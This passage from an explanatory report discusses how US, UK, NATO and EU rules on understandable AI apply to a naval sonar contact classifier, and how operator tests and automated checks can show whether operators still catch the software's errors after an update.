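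The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version by 3 September and a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2023 wording may therefore no longer be in force by December 2026.

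The 2023 version of the directive requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the consequences of an unintended attack. The right people must therefore be able to explain the technology, but the operator need not see an explanation for every label. Trained operators must be able to readily understand their display, which must also give clear feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also includes the department's ethical principles. One of these, traceability, requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed.

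UK and NATO policies on AI could both cover a sonar classifier, even if it has no link to a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It implements a 2022 policy that requires AI systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, apply to AI that the alliance and its members develop or consider deploying, and call for applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent".

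The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sold its seabed classifier for civilian surveys, the exemption would not cover those sales, though the Act's strictest duties apply only to certain high-risk uses.

A test can provide evidence for some of these demands but not all:

| Demand | What the four-condition test can show | What needs other evidence |
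|---|---|---|
| Operators understand the display | Whether they interpret the label, confidence and warnings correctly and act on them | Whether they still do so months later |
| Operators understand the system's limits | Whether they catch its errors in the conditions tested | How they respond to unfamiliar kinds of error |
| Relevant personnel can explain the technology | Very little | Faithfulness tests, training records and design documents |
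| People exercise judgment over the use of force | Whether they reject wrong labels under time pressure | Whether commanders receive the warnings and have authority to wait |

The display in the worked example could meet the requirement to be readily understandable even if operators were wrong to believe its explanations. The wording quoted above does not set a minimum share of the software's errors that operators must catch, so a navy would have to add that figure to its own requirements.

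Project teams may also fail to follow broad principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, conducted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small share of more than 300 projects.

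### Retesting after an update

An update can make the software more accurate but the team of operator and software less accurate, which a test of the software alone would not show. In the worked example without explanations, the operator caught 19 of the software's 30 errors and let 11 through. Suppose an update cuts the errors to 24, of which 12 are familiar and 12 are new errors on flat sand, where the operator has learned to rely on the software. If the operator catches eight of the familiar errors and two of the new ones, 14 get through instead of 11.

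The directive requires appropriate testing of any changes made after the first operational tests, using automated tools whenever feasible, to ensure that the changes haven't weakened critical safety features. It also requires monitoring for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests. These provisions mainly concern how the system behaves and do not specifically require operators to try each update. In the survey that KJZZ describes, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

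NSPM-11 also orders standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI, due for internal review within 120 days. These methods could make retests easier to compare, especially if they cover operators as well as software.

A full operator test after every update is impractical for a system such as SensorMAX, which Lockheed Martin says crews can retrain in under five minutes. Developers could still run automated checks each time. They would keep a set of identified contacts out of training, run the old and new versions on it, and list every contact that only the new version gets wrong. They would also repeat the calibration and faithfulness tests, because retraining can change the confidence figures and explanations even when the labels stay the same. The test set needs new recordings from time to time, or it will contain no examples of the sounds that prompted the update.

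If the new errors are few and resemble the old ones, the automated checks may be enough. If they involve another class or type of seabed, a few operators should classify a sample of those contacts before the update goes to sea. A new type of explanation or a different sonar requires repeating the full four-condition test. If an urgent update has to go out before this testing, the display could mark the affected classes, for example "Trawler: retrained today, not yet tested with operators".
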